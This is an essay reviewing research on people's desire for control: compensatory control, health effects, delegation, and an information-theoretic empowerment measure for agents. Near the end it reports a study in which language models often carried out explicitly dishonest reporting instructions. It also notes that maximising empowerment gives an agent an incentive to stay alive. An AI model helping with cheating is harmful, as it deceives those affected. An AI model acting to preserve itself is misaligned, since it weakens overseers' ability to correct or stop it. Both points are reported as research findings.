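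According to compensatory control theory, people dislike feeling that events are random. People who cannot affect events can reduce this discomfort by believing that something else keeps those events in order, such as God, a strong government, a social hierarchy or a pattern that others have missed.

In 2008, the psychologist Aaron Kay and colleagues asked people to describe a recent pleasant event over which they had either total control or none. The participants then rated how likely it was that God existed. Those who had recalled an event outside their control believed more strongly in a God who controls events, but not in a God described only as a creator. Using pleasant events helped rule out that people had turned to God because they were upset.

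*Compensatory control and religious beliefs* (Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2018) points out that the original experiment had nine people per group. If the real effect is as large as the average in later research, an experiment of that size would detect it only 12% to 17% of the time.

*Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception* (Whitson and Galinsky, 2008) tested whether people without control see patterns that are not there. As National Geographic's *Lacking control drives false conclusions, conspiracy theories and superstitions* describes, students saw pairs of symbols and tried to work out which symbol stood for a hidden concept. For some, there was no concept and the feedback was random, so nothing they did could improve their score. The students then looked at grainy pictures, half of which contained a faint object such as a chair or a boat.

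All the students found about 95% of the real objects in the pictures, according to Kellogg Insight's *Seeing Is Believing, Unless It Isn’t*. But those who had received random feedback reported objects in 43% of the pictures of only dots, significantly more often than the other students. In further experiments, people who lacked control were more likely to see conspiracies, superstitious connections and false links in stock market information.

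The symbol task changes more than how much control students have. Students with random feedback spent ten rounds looking for a pattern they had been led to expect, and this may have made them more willing to guess. Since nearly everyone found the real objects, the results cannot show whether these students had become better at spotting faint objects or just more willing to report them.

Many similar experiments followed. A 2015 review by Landau and colleagues combined 55 studies and estimated an average correlation of 0.24 between threats to control and belief in some kind of order. When other researchers corrected an apparent error and allowed for unpublished failures, the estimate fell to 0.19.

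*Experimental manipulations of personal control do not increase illusory pattern perception* (van Elk and Lodder, 2018) also reports seven new experiments. Threats to control did not increase magical thinking, belief in conspiracies or the paranormal, or the tendency to detect other agents, and the evidence favoured no effect. An average across published studies is less convincing when journals have been more likely to publish positive results, even after the average is corrected for this bias.

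Hoogeveen and colleagues, including Kay, repeated Kay's experiment with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States. They registered their method and analysis in advance. The table shows how strongly people believed in a controlling God, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Country | Recalled an event they controlled | Recalled an event they did not control |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2.76 | 2.55 |
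| United States | 3.20 | 3.37 |

In the Netherlands, the results were about 5 times more likely if the memory task had no effect than if it had one, and in the United States they were 11 times more likely. The difference between the groups was no larger among religious Americans.

But the memory task did not change how much control people felt they had over their lives. This makes the experiment a poor test of the theory, because people who do not feel a loss of control have nothing to compensate for. Some of the uncontrollable events they remembered were hardly threatening, such as a neighbour paying for dinner. Kay and colleagues had found in a separate pilot study that the task did reduce felt control, so it may work in some groups and not others. If it generally fails, though, the original result is not good evidence for the theory either.

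Hoogeveen and colleagues found that Americans who felt less control over their lives believed more strongly in a controlling God. The link was weak. In a random pair of Americans, ignoring ties, the one who felt less control would have the stronger belief about 57% of the time. Dutch participants showed no such link. The researchers suggest that religion is less available as a source of order in the Netherlands, where people may rely on the government or science instead, but they did not test this.

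Causation in the American result may also run the other way, since someone who believes that God plans everything has a reason to think they control less themselves. A survey at one point in time cannot distinguish this from the explanation that people believe in God because they lack control.

### Do people want control or a predictable world?

Even if losing control makes people look for order, it doesn't follow that they want control for themselves. A God who decides everything gives believers no more power over events, unless they think that prayer can change God's plans. A pattern in stock prices is at least something people can act on, because someone who can predict the market can make money from it. But people who believe that a secret group runs the world can usually do little about it.

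Whitson and Galinsky combined the motive for control with the motive for predictability. The University of Texas at Austin's *loss of control leads people to seek order through superstition ritual* (2008) describes their idea as a need for control and for the ability to reduce uncertainty and predict which actions will help. Their symbol task cannot separate the two motives because random feedback is both uncontrollable and unpredictable.

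Two other findings suggest that distress matters more than either motive. Scientific American reports that in one of Whitson and Galinsky's experiments, people who had lost control stopped seeing false patterns after they wrote about their most important values. Writing about values makes people feel more secure, but it doesn't give them control over the task or make the task easier to predict. *Lacking Control* describes two experiments in which people without control saw more false patterns in unpleasant situations but fewer in pleasant ones. If people needed control for its own sake, losing it should have had the same effect in both. This result also conflicts with Kay's, which came from pleasant memories. Neither finding is secure, because so many replications in this field have failed.

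A better experiment would vary control and predictability separately. One group could turn off an unpleasant noise with a button. A second group would have no button, but the noise would stop after a fixed, visible countdown. For a third group, the noise would stop at random. If people mainly want a predictable world, the countdown should make them see fewer false patterns, just as the button does. If they want control, only the button should help. Gunnar's experiment with the frightening toy came close to this design, and a warning signal did not help one-year-olds the way control did. But a baby's fear of a toy is different from an adult's belief in God or a conspiracy, and an adult who trusts whoever is in charge may be content to let them have control.

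## Does having control make people healthier?

In laboratory experiments, people who believe they can stop something unpleasant often cope with it better, even if they never try to stop it. Psychologists and epidemiologists have looked for similar benefits in nursing homes, offices and whole populations, where people may have a lot of control or very little for years.

### A button that almost nobody pressed

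Around 1970, the psychologists David Glass and Jerome Singer played students loud bursts of foreign speech mixed with the sound of office machines. Some students had a button that would end the noise. The experimenters said they preferred that students not use it, and almost none did, so students with and without the button heard the same noise. Both groups' bodily reactions faded during the session. Afterwards, in a quiet room, students who'd had the button kept trying for longer at unsolvable puzzles and missed fewer mistakes when proofreading than those who hadn't.

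Leotti and colleagues cite findings of this kind as evidence that control helps people who never use it. The psychologist Suzanne Miller offered another explanation in 1979. A person with a button knows that the noise cannot become worse than they are willing to bear, because they would press the button before that happened. Knowing this is useful even if they never press it.

A false belief in control can also calm people. In 1970, James Geer and colleagues gave students electric shocks lasting six seconds, then told half of them that reacting quickly to each shock would shorten the next ones. In fact, every student's shocks dropped to three seconds. Those who thought they had shortened the shocks themselves showed fewer of the small changes in skin conductance that indicate arousal.

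The evidence on cortisol is harder to interpret. In 2004, Sally Dickerson and Margaret Kemeny combined 208 laboratory studies of stress and found that cortisol rose most when people faced a task they could not control while others judged them. Many of these tasks were impossible to do well, so people were failing in public as well as lacking control. All of these effects also lasted minutes or hours, so they do not show that control improves long-term health.

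### Plants and films in a nursing home

The most famous attempt to improve health by giving people control took place in a Connecticut nursing home. Langer and Judith Rodin reported it in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976). They suspected that having almost no decisions to make caused some of the residents' decline, and that this decline might be reversible.

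The home's administrator held a meeting on each of two floors, telling fourth-floor residents that they were responsible for themselves and could decide how to arrange their furniture and spend their time. They could also choose a plant to look after and a night to watch a film. On the second floor, the administrator stressed that the staff were responsible for making residents happy. These residents also received plants, but the nurses watered them, and the staff decided which night each resident would see the film.

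Three weeks later, the fourth-floor residents were more alert and active. The nurses judged that 93% of them had improved, compared with 21% on the second floor. The change in happiness was much smaller. According to the World Database of Happiness's *Correlational findings*, the average happiness score rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on the fourth floor and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the second.

The researchers randomly assigned treatments to floors, not to individual residents. With only one floor per treatment, a popular nurse or a flu outbreak on either floor could produce a difference that looks like an effect of control. The World Database of Happiness records 45 respondents and a non-response rate of 51%. The administrator also changed several things at once, so residents may have responded to the encouragement, the extra activity or the plants. The speech on the second floor may have discouraged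 people who would otherwise have stayed the same.

### Did the residents live longer?

Rodin and Langer returned after 18 months and reported in 1977 that fewer of the fourth-floor residents had died. They later published a correction, because they had made an error in the statistical test. Green (2014), a psychologist who looked up the correction, gives the figures:

| Group | Died | Survived | Share who died |
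|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for themselves | 7 | 40 | 15% |
| Staff responsible | 13 | 31 | 30% |

The original test statistic, z, was 3.14, which would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The corrected value was 1.74, which would occur about 8% of the time. Green also ran a more common test on the same numbers, and that result also missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

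The odds of dying were 2.4 times as high in the group that depended on staff. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.85 to 6.7, so the data are compatible with anything from a very large benefit from control to slight harm. Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats the 91 residents as independent although they lived on only two floors.

Many readers never learned of the correction. James Coyne, a psychologist and critic of the study, counted 848 citations of the study and six of the correction, according to the trade magazine column *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?* In the correction, Rodin and Langer had called the result "only marginally significant" and asked for more caution. In 2010, Leotti and colleagues still listed longer life among the experiment's effects when they argued that control is a biological need.

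### What happened when the visits stopped?

Richard Schulz ran a better-controlled experiment in 1976, with 40 residents of a retirement home. Schiamberg (1985), in *The Ecology of Older Adult Locus of Control, Mindlessness, and Self-Esteem*, describes the four groups, to which Schulz assigned individual residents at random:

- The first group decided how often college students would visit and how long they would stay.
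- The second group knew in advance when the visits would happen but could not change them.
- The third group received visits without warning.
- The fourth group received no visits.

Schulz matched the number and length of the visits across the first three groups, so the design resembles the yoked experiments with animals. Residents who controlled the visits did better than those who received them at random or not at all, but no better than those who only knew when to expect them. The benefit seems to have come from predictability, though with about ten residents per group, Schulz could have missed a small extra benefit from control.

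Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed up the residents two to three and a half years after the programme ended. Those who had controlled or predicted the visits had declined in health and enthusiasm for life, while the other two groups had stayed fairly stable. Schulz and Hanusa suggested that the different methods explained why Langer and Rodin's benefits seemed to last. Residents who learn that they can run their own day can go on doing so, but those who control only a student's visits lose that control when the student leaves. If this is right, giving people control temporarily may do more harm than good.

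Later experiments in nursing homes were also small. One from the early 1980s, listed by the World Database of Happiness, had 40 residents in three groups. One group heard a message about making their own decisions and took charge of a bird feeder at their window, while another heard that their happiness was the staff's responsibility. Any benefit to the first group could have come from watching the birds rather than from having control. *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence* compared 14 residents who received a message about choice and real opportunities to choose with 14 who heard about the home's commitment to caring for them. The first group had higher self-esteem afterward and felt more competent. In a 2010 study with only 27 participants, Craig Knight and colleagues found that care-home residents who helped decide how to decorate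 their shared rooms felt better and used the rooms more.

None of these experiments was large enough to test for an effect on survival. They provide modest evidence that having more say over daily life improves residents' mood and activity, and almost no evidence that it makes them live longer.

### Job control and heart disease

Epidemiologists can follow thousands of people for years, but they usually cannot assign people more or less control. The Whitehall II study followed 10,308 British civil servants aged 35 to 55 at the start. Participants rated how much say they had over their work, and personnel managers separately rated the jobs. Hans Bosma and colleagues reported in 1997 that people with low job control on two occasions, three years apart, had 1.93 times the odds of later heart disease compared with people who had high control both times (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 2.77).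 Job grade, a gloomy temperament and standard risk factors such as smoking did not explain the difference.

The managers' ratings help rule out the possibility that unhappy people rated both their jobs and their health badly. But the outcomes included self-reported chest pain, which is less reliable than a recorded heart attack.

Larger studies have found smaller effects. In 2012, Mika Kivimäki and colleagues pooled data on 197,473 people from 13 European studies. They looked at job strain, which combines high demands with low control, and counted only heart attacks and deaths from heart disease. People with job strain had 1.23 times the risk of other workers. About 2,360 people had a heart attack or died of heart disease over an average of seven and a half years, which works out to roughly 14 cases per 1,000 people with job strain and 12 per 1,000 without it.

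About 15% of the workers had job strain. The share of heart disease that would disappear without it, if the link is entirely causal, is:

0.15 × (1.23 − 1) / [1 + 0.15 × (1.23 − 1)] ≈ 3.3%

Kivimäki and colleagues also found a risk ratio of 1.43 in previously published data and 1.16 in unpublished data, which suggests that researchers were more likely to publish strong results. Job strain requires high demands as well as low control, so the pooled figure cannot show how much of the risk comes from lack of control.

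In a 2020 meta-analysis, Tania Taouk and colleagues looked at low job control separately. Workers with low control had about 1.2 times the risk of dying from any cause and 1.5 times the risk of dying from heart disease.

### Does low control cause illness, or illness low control?

Well-paid people tend to have more control at work and better housing, diets and medical care, so control and health could be linked even if control has no effect on health. Researchers adjust for pay or job grade, but two people in the same grade can still differ in their savings, their debts or whether they grew up poor.

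Illness can also reduce control. Someone with a weak heart may move to a less demanding post, and someone who can no longer climb stairs is right to report less control over their life. Suppose 1,000 people are ill and 1,000 are healthy. Over ten years, 20% of the ill people and 5% of the healthy people die, whatever they believe about control. If 70% of the ill and 30% of the healthy feel they have little control, deaths in the low-control group will be:

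(700 × 0.20) + (300 × 0.05) = 155 out of 1,000

The high-control group will have 60 + 35 = 95 deaths. People who feel little control are 63% more likely to die, even though control has no effect on anyone's health.

Researchers can check for this by leaving out people who fall ill soon after the study begins, since they may already have been unwell. When Kivimäki and colleagues left out the first three years, the risk ratio for job strain rose slightly, to 1.31. Existing illness is therefore unlikely to explain the whole link, although heart disease can develop over decades.

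Randomised trials would provide stronger evidence, but a 2007 review by Matt Egan and colleagues found none among 18 studies of workplace changes meant to give employees more say. Employees' mental health often improved when they gained more control. There was less evidence that their physical health improved, and in two workplaces that were cutting jobs at the same time, employees' health got worse.

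### Perceived control and mortality in old age

Studies of older people mostly measure perceived control. *Socioeconomic Inequalities in Mortality After Age 67* (2021) found that perceived control and wealth each independently predicted mortality in a country with an extensive welfare state. Nicholas Turiano and colleagues followed about 6,000 Americans for 14 years and reported in 2014 that perceived control predicted survival among people with little education but not among the well educated. Perhaps a belief in control matters more to people with fewer other advantages. The belief may also be a sign of better circumstances that the researchers did not measure.

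The link seems to weaken near the end of life. *Awareness of Age-Related Change as a Behavioral Determinant of Survival Time* (2021) found no reliable effect of perceived control on survival among very old people. It also describes an earlier German study in which perceived control predicted mortality much less well among people whose life satisfaction was falling fast, as often happens shortly before death.

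Researchers disagree about how much perceived control declines with age. Drewelies (2017) cites some studies that found only a small decline in old age and another that found a steep one. The size of the decline may depend on the kind of control. In *Aging-Related Changes in Daily Stressor Control and General Perceived Control*, Cerino, Charles and colleagues (2022) interviewed 2,021 adults about each day's problems over eight days, then repeated the interviews about nine years later. By the second round, people felt less control over their daily problems, mainly because they felt less control over those at home.

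Daily interviews also let researchers compare the same person on different days, so that wealth, education and personality stay the same. Cerino, Mogle and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Perceived Control Over Daily Stress*, found that people were in a better mood on days when they felt more control over their problems. However, easy problems are more controllable and less upsetting, and a bad mood may also make people feel less in control. The result concerns daily mood and is weak evidence about disease.

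### When control does harm

When Jay Weiss randomly assigned rats to have control over shocks or not, the rats with control developed fewer ulcers. Control became harmful when a rat had to respond constantly and got little sign that its responses were working, or when each response also brought a shock. In 1958, Joseph Brady and colleagues had reported the opposite result in monkeys. One monkey in each of four pairs could prevent shocks to both by pressing a lever, and it had to keep pressing for hours at a time. These "executive" monkeys developed stomach ulcers and seemed to die from having control, while their partners did not develop ulcers. But Brady had given the lever to the monkeys that learned to press fastest, and these may have been more prone to ulcers from the start.

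Whether control improves people's health may depend on how confident they are in their abilities. John Schaubroeck and Deryl Merritt reported in 1997 that among workers with demanding jobs, more control was associated with lower blood pressure in those who were confident in their abilities and higher blood pressure in those who were not. For employees who doubt they can do the job, more control means more responsibility for failing at it.

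Belief in control can also lead people to refuse help or blame themselves for events they cannot change. Schiamberg warns that an older person who insists on handling every crisis alone may end up miserable, and that hoping to control events without a feasible way to do so can be self-destructive. The 2021 study of very old people found tentative evidence that fatalism protected them, possibly because accepting what they could not change spared them the strain of fighting it.

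### Is control healthy because people evolved to need it?

Leotti and colleagues suggest that people and animals may have come to find control rewarding because it reduces the effects of stress. The laboratory experiments support the claim that control reduces these effects, but as in the animal experiments, people could benefit from control without wanting it.

There is also a simpler reason for control to reduce stress. A stress response prepares the body for danger but also strains it. An animal that can end the danger has less need to stay on alert, so natural selection could favour a brain that reduces the stress response once the animal's actions work, as the brains of male rats seem to do. Such a brain would need to detect control without the animal having to enjoy it.

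Even if having control did help nursing home residents live longer, that would be weak evidence that the motive for control evolved. Natural selection favours traits that help animals leave surviving offspring, and the residents were long past having children. Most of the heart disease in the job studies also comes too late in life to matter much to selection. Evidence that control helped young people or animals to survive and reproduce would be more direct.

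## When do people prefer to let others decide?

Patients let doctors choose their treatment, and savers let fund managers choose their investments. When Freundt and colleagues offered people two lotteries they liked equally, about a quarter preferred someone else to choose. Psychologists have studied several possible reasons why people give up control, even if they value it for its own sake: they may have too many options or only bad ones, fear blame, lack skill, or want to avoid effort.

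### Too many options

In an experiment reported in 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table in a grocery store with either 6 or 24 exotic jams. Everyone who stopped received a coupon for $1 off. The larger display attracted more people, but only 3% of those who stopped there used the coupon to buy a jam, compared with 30% at the smaller display. In a second experiment, people picked a chocolate from 6 or 30. Those with 30 found choosing more enjoyable but harder, and they were less satisfied with their chocolate. When offered either money or a box of chocolates as payment, only 12% of them took the chocolates, compared with 48% of those who had chosen from six.

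This effect, known as choice overload, is close to zero on average across experiments. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. It measured the difference between small and large sets in standard deviations, with positive numbers meaning overload. The average was 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12). Even at 0.12, a random person choosing from the small set would be more satisfied than a random person choosing from the large one only about 53% of the time. Scheibehenne also repeated the jam experiment with 504 people in a German supermarket and found no overload.

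Real effects in opposite directions can produce an average near zero. The variation between experiments suggests that the true effect ranges from about −0.7 to 0.7, depending on the setting. But most of this variation disappeared when Scheibehenne and colleagues left out the six highest and six lowest results, so a few unusual experiments may explain it.

Whether people know what they want does seem to matter. In a 2003 experiment by Alexander Chernev, people picked a chocolate from 4 or 16 and could later exchange it. Those without a clear idea of their ideal chocolate were less attached to their pick if they had chosen from 16 (an effect of 0.72), while those with a clear idea were more attached (−0.36).

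*When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman, 2015) analysed 99 results from 7,202 people. It found more overload when the options were complex, the decision was difficult, people were unsure of their preferences, or people wanted to save effort. After allowing for these four factors, it found a significant overall effect. A large set of options can cause overload under some conditions and help under others, so this finding is consistent with the earlier average of zero.

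Researchers disagree about whether different measures of choice overload are interchangeable. Chernev and colleagues concluded that satisfaction, regret, putting off a choice and wanting to switch are. But McShane and Böckenholt (2017), in *Multilevel Multivariate Meta-analysis with Application to Choice Overload*, found that the size of the effect varies substantially with the measure.

Choice overload is weak evidence that people want others to decide. A shopper who walks away from a display of 24 jams may have decided not to buy any, and has not asked anyone else to pick one.

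### Only bad options

Botti and Iyengar (2004), in *The Psychological Pleasure and Pain of Choosing*, found that people who chose for themselves were more satisfied than people who did not, but only when the options were attractive. One experiment used yogurts with attractive flavours, such as mint and cocoa, or unattractive ones, such as celery seed and chili powder. People had expected to be happier choosing even from unattractive options, so they may insist on choosing when it will make them feel worse.

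Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009), in *Tragic Choices*, analysed interviews with 19 parents whose babies had died in intensive care after life support was withdrawn or limited. The American parents had made the decision themselves, while doctors had made it for the French parents. American parents often expressed guilt, and one said she felt she had "played a part in an execution". None of the French parents mentioned guilt. Who made the decision may not fully explain this difference, because the American parents also dealt with more frequent changes of medical staff, and the two countries may differ in how much people trust doctors.

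To isolate the effect of deciding, the researchers asked 177 students to imagine being the parent of Julie, a premature baby on a ventilator. Continuing treatment carried a 40% chance of death or severe disability, while withdrawing it meant certain death. Some students made the choice themselves, and others read that the doctors had decided to withdraw treatment. The table compares students who chose withdrawal with those who read about both options before learning of the doctors' decision. Ratings are from 1 to 9.

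| | Student decided | Doctors decided |
|---|---|---|
| Negative feelings | 7.35 | 6.61 |
| Liked having, or not having, to decide | 1.60 | 6.54 |
| Would rather have had the other role | 2.74 | 4.76 |

Students who made the decision themselves hated having to make it, but had little wish for the doctors to make it instead. Students whose doctors decided were happier with their role but more willing to give it up. The same pattern appeared in two further experiments.

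Botti and colleagues conclude that tragic choices weaken the desire for autonomy, but they did not compare these choices with ordinary ones, so their results cannot show this. The students' reluctance to swap roles suggests that much of that desire remained. The students also only imagined the situation, and some may have answered as they thought a good parent should.

The researchers attribute the worse feelings of the students who decided to a sense of having caused the death. This cannot fully explain the result, because a third group, who read about the doctors' decision without hearing of the alternative, felt just as bad (7.53). People may accept someone else's decision more easily when they know what the options were.

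### Avoiding blame

A later experiment used the same story but varied how responsible the students would feel. In one version, the doctors said they thought withdrawing treatment was the only option, but left the decision to the parent. The students who decided then felt no worse than those who did not (6.81 and 6.89), whereas without this advice they felt worse (7.42 and 6.40). A firm recommendation therefore seemed to ease the burden of deciding.

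People also hand over decisions to avoid responsibility. In eight experiments, Steffel and Williams, in *Delegating Decisions*, found that people delegated difficult choices whether or not the choice was important and whether or not the other person was an expert. Someone worried only about the result would be expected to care more about expertise. Expecting disappointment at a bad result and expecting regret at having made the wrong decision both contributed to delegation, but only expected regret led to it directly.

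The same motive can explain why people delegate more when the decision affects someone else. Northeastern University's *New research explores why people 'pass the buck'* reports that people were two or three times as likely to delegate an unappealing choice when choosing for another person as when choosing for themselves. Ordering a bad meal for a colleague takes no more effort than ordering one for oneself, but the colleague can complain. People may also delegate because they don't know the colleague's tastes, although this should matter less when all the meals are equally bad.

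### Lack of skill and effort

In a 1989 review, the psychologist Jerry Burger argued that people dislike having more control if it makes a good result less likely or makes them worry about how others will judge them. In an experiment by Suzanne Miller, people could avoid electric shocks by reacting quickly to a signal, or let a partner react for them. They tended to hand over control when they believed the partner was faster. Someone who wants fewer shocks should do this whether or not they also like control.

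Trust in the person choosing can matter as well as that person's skill. In a review of choice freedom, Botti and colleagues describe an experiment in which European American children enjoyed a maths task more and performed better when they had chosen it. Asian American children did better when a member of their own group had chosen it for them. The Asian American children may have seen the decision as partly their own. Similarly, Chinese adolescents in another study did not feel a loss of autonomy when they followed parental advice they valued.

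It is harder to show that people delegate to save effort, because difficult decisions also bring more regret. In one experiment in the 2010 meta-analysis, people choosing from 30 pencils were less satisfied than people choosing from 6 when each pencil had six attributes (effect size 0.81), but not when it had only one (−0.12). In another, with only 42 participants, offering 30 chocolates instead of 6 greatly reduced satisfaction under time pressure (1.21) but hardly affected it otherwise (0.08). Both results suggest that comparing options can become too much work, but participants in these experiments could not hand that work to someone else.

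*Self-regulatory strength and consumers' relinquishment of decision control* found that delegating a decision took less effort than making it, but that people who delegated then showed less self-control. It suggests this happens because giving up a decision threatens self-esteem, and coping with that threat uses up a limited supply of self-control. The theory that self-control draws on a limited supply is now doubtful, since 23 laboratories jointly repeated a standard test of it in 2016 and found almost no effect.

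### Can they take the decision back?

Leotti and colleagues argue that delegating is itself a way of exercising control. This is convincing when people can change their minds, but much less so when they cannot. People who let a friend order dinner can usually overrule the friend or order for themselves next time, but if they sign away the right to manage their own money, they may never get it back.

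Most of the experiments fall between these cases. In the project game and the task with shapes, people could not reverse a decision they had handed over, but they could decide for themselves in the next round. Steffel and Williams also studied single decisions. In the story about Julie, the researchers assigned the decision to the parent or the doctors, so nobody delegated it. Botti and colleagues note that in an earlier study, people were willing to leave hypothetical treatment decisions to doctors. They suggest that people who give up a choice are still making a decision, unlike people whose choice is taken away.

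Korting (2019), in *Taking a Load Off*, tested how people react to a possible loss of control. Participants earned $1 for each word they found in a puzzle and could pay to have 60 seconds instead of 30. They then stated the highest fixed fee they would accept to avoid a lottery that might remove the option to buy more time. For someone who does not care about risk or control, this fee should be:

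fee = (1 − p) × price + p × value of the extra time

Here p is the probability of losing the option. If the extra time is worth $2 to a person, costs 50 cents and will be unavailable 10% of the time, the formula predicts a fee of 65 cents. A person who would pay 75 cents values keeping the option about 15% more than predicted.

On average, participants paid 9% to 32% more than predicted. The extra amount grew almost in proportion to both the probability of losing the option and the amount at stake. Participants may have valued control itself, but their explanations also fit the simpler possibility that they overestimated how useful the option would be.

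Korting designed the experiment to resemble contracts that pay households to let an electricity company switch off their air conditioning when demand is high. Across 32 such programmes covered in a 2016 report, an average of only 9.4% of households took part. Surveys suggest that people dislike being controlled and distrust energy companies, but many households may never have considered joining.

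None of these studies asked people to give up a kind of decision permanently. Permanent delegation can still appeal to someone who does not trust their future self, much as some pigeons avoided a key that would tempt them.

### Letting a machine decide

In 2025, Xin Qin and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 163 studies that compared attitudes towards AI and human decisions. People preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than a person and the decision did not need to account for their individual circumstances. If either condition was missing, they tended to prefer a human. This agrees with Burger's argument about skill, but better performance alone may not persuade people to let AI choose their medical treatment.

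People are much more willing to use an algorithm when they can adjust its predictions, even slightly. In 2016, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported experiments in which people earned a bonus for accurately predicting students' test scores, using either their own predictions or a statistical model's. About a third chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, compared with about three quarters when they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentile points. In a second experiment, about 70% chose the model whether the limit was 10, 5 or 2 points, compared with 47% when they could not adjust its predictions.

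The participants may have hoped to correct the model's mistakes, but with a 2-point limit, even someone who always adjusted in the right direction could reduce the average error of 17.5 points by only about 11%. People seemed to want some control but to care little about how much they had. Similarly, Munuera and colleagues found that people's preference for choosing hardly changed when the experiment made their choices of image less reliable.

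Delegating to a machine can also let people get what they want while feeling less responsible for it. In 2025, Nils Köbis and colleagues published 13 studies of this. In many of them, people earned more by reporting higher die rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75% when they gave a machine explicit rules for what to report. When they only had to set the machine a goal between accuracy and profit, 12% to 16% were honest.

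Dishonesty rose whether people chose to delegate to a machine or had to, so the increase did not come only from dishonest people choosing to delegate. When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, they did not consistently request more cheating from machines than from other people. But the language models carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than human assistants did. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

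People who set the goal to profit still had control over the result, since they could have asked for accuracy. They gave up only the act of reporting a false number. This is further evidence that people can want the effects of a decision without wanting to be seen making it.

### Is control worthless here, or just too costly?

A person who values control may still delegate if deciding costs too much. They should decide for themselves when:

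own expected result + value of choosing > other's expected result + cost of deciding

The drawbacks of deciding include effort, regret and blame. Suppose the result would be equally good whoever decides. Someone who values choosing at 50p but would pay £2 to avoid the worry of a difficult decision should pay up to £1.50 to delegate it. So should someone who places no value on choosing and would pay £1.50 to avoid the worry. If both people delegate, we can't tell from that which of them values control.

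The evidence shows that people do not always want to decide, but it is still consistent with control having intrinsic value. It suggests that for many people this value is small enough for ordinary worries to outweigh it. The students who hated deciding Julie's fate but did not want the doctors to decide are the clearest sign that people can want control even when deciding is very unpleasant.

But if researchers can explain every refusal by assuming that the burden of deciding was large enough, the theory predicts nothing. A better experiment would start with an easy decision. People would either choose between two guaranteed prizes they liked equally or let someone else choose. Both options would take the same effort, and nobody would learn who had decided. The researchers would then add difficulty, possible regret and blame one at a time. People who value control should pay a little to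 make the easy choice themselves, and delegate only when the added burden outweighs the value they place on choosing. People who place no value on control should be indifferent at first and delegate as soon as deciding becomes at all burdensome. Anyone who paid to avoid even the easy choice would be evidence against a universal liking for control. The quarter of people who wanted someone else to pick between equally good lotteries come close to being such evidence, but they may have been avoiding the regret of picking a losing lottery.

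## How is empowerment defined and used to train agents?

To build a preference for control into a robot or computer program, designers have to specify how much control each situation offers. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed a measure of this that does not depend on any particular goal. They took the idea partly from board games such as Othello, where a player with more possible moves is usually better off. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, give the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even when they have no bottle to open.

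### The formula

The empowerment of a situation is:

E = max I(A; S′), over all choices of p(A)

where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′|A)

- A is a sequence of n actions, which the agent fixes in advance. The number n is the horizon.
- S′ is what the agent's sensors register after the last action.
- H(S′) is the uncertainty about S′, in bits, for someone who does not know the actions. It is high when the actions can lead to many different results.
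- H(S′|A) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who does know the actions. It is high when the results are random.
- I(A; S′), the mutual information, is the difference between the two. It measures how much the result reveals about the actions.
- p(A) is the probability of each possible sequence. Empowerment uses whichever probabilities make the mutual information largest.

Information theorists call this maximum the channel capacity. For a telephone line, it is the most information a message can carry through the noise. In empowerment, the actions are the message, the environment is the line, and the agent's sensors are the receiver.

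The mutual information is the same quantity as the transfer entropy in the model by Ligneul and colleagues, which fell to zero for a person who pressed only one of two working buttons. Empowerment does not fall to zero in this case, because it depends on what the agent could do rather than on what it usually does.

A panel with three buttons shows the effect of taking the maximum. One button always turns a light green, another always turns it red, and the third turns it green or red at random with equal probability. If an agent presses each button a third of the time, the uncertainty about the colour is 1 bit. Knowing which button was pressed leaves an average uncertainty of ⅓ bit, so the mutual information is ⅔ bit. If the agent presses only the two reliable buttons, half the time each, the mutual information is 1 bit. No other probabilities give a higher value, so the empowerment is 1 bit,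 and the random button does not change it.

These probabilities are used only to score a situation. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) stresses that they do not predict how the agent will behave. An agent can have high empowerment while standing still.

### Moving on a grid

Klyubin and colleagues illustrated the measure with an agent on a square grid. At each step it can move to one of the four neighbouring cells or stay where it is. Its sensor reports its position, and its moves always work unless a wall is in the way. Because nothing is random, H(S′|A) is zero, and the best probabilities make every reachable cell equally likely. Empowerment is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of cells the agent can reach:

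| Horizon | In the open | In a corner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 3 cells, 1.58 bits |
| 2 steps | 13 cells, 3.70 bits | 6 cells, 2.58 bits |
| 5 steps | 61 cells, 5.93 bits | 21 cells, 4.39 bits |

More actions do not increase empowerment if they lead to the same place. The 25 possible sequences of two moves end in only 13 different cells, partly because going left and then up leads to the same cell as going up and then left.

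An agent that moves towards higher empowerment will leave a corner. In a maze of 100 cells, Klyubin and colleagues found that cells with high empowerment over ten steps tended to have short average distances to the rest of the maze. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) proves more generally that states with high empowerment lie at the centre of what an agent can reach. Empowerment also gives an agent an incentive to stay alive, because a dead agent's actions all have the same effect, so its empowerment is zero.

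### Unreliable actions and the yoked animal

Now take an agent with two actions and two possible results, where the results are swapped 10% of the time. Its empowerment is:

E = 1 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.53 bits

So an error in one action out of ten removes almost half of the agent's control by this measure. If the swaps happen half the time, the result is random and empowerment is zero. If they happen every time, empowerment is 1 bit again, because the actions still determine the results, but in reverse.

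In the experiment with three groups of dogs, a dog in the escape group had 1 bit of empowerment over whether the shock continued, because pressing its panel reliably stopped the shock. A yoked dog's panel did nothing, so knowing whether the dog pressed it did not reduce the uncertainty about the shock. H(S′|A) was therefore equal to H(S′), and the dog's empowerment was zero.

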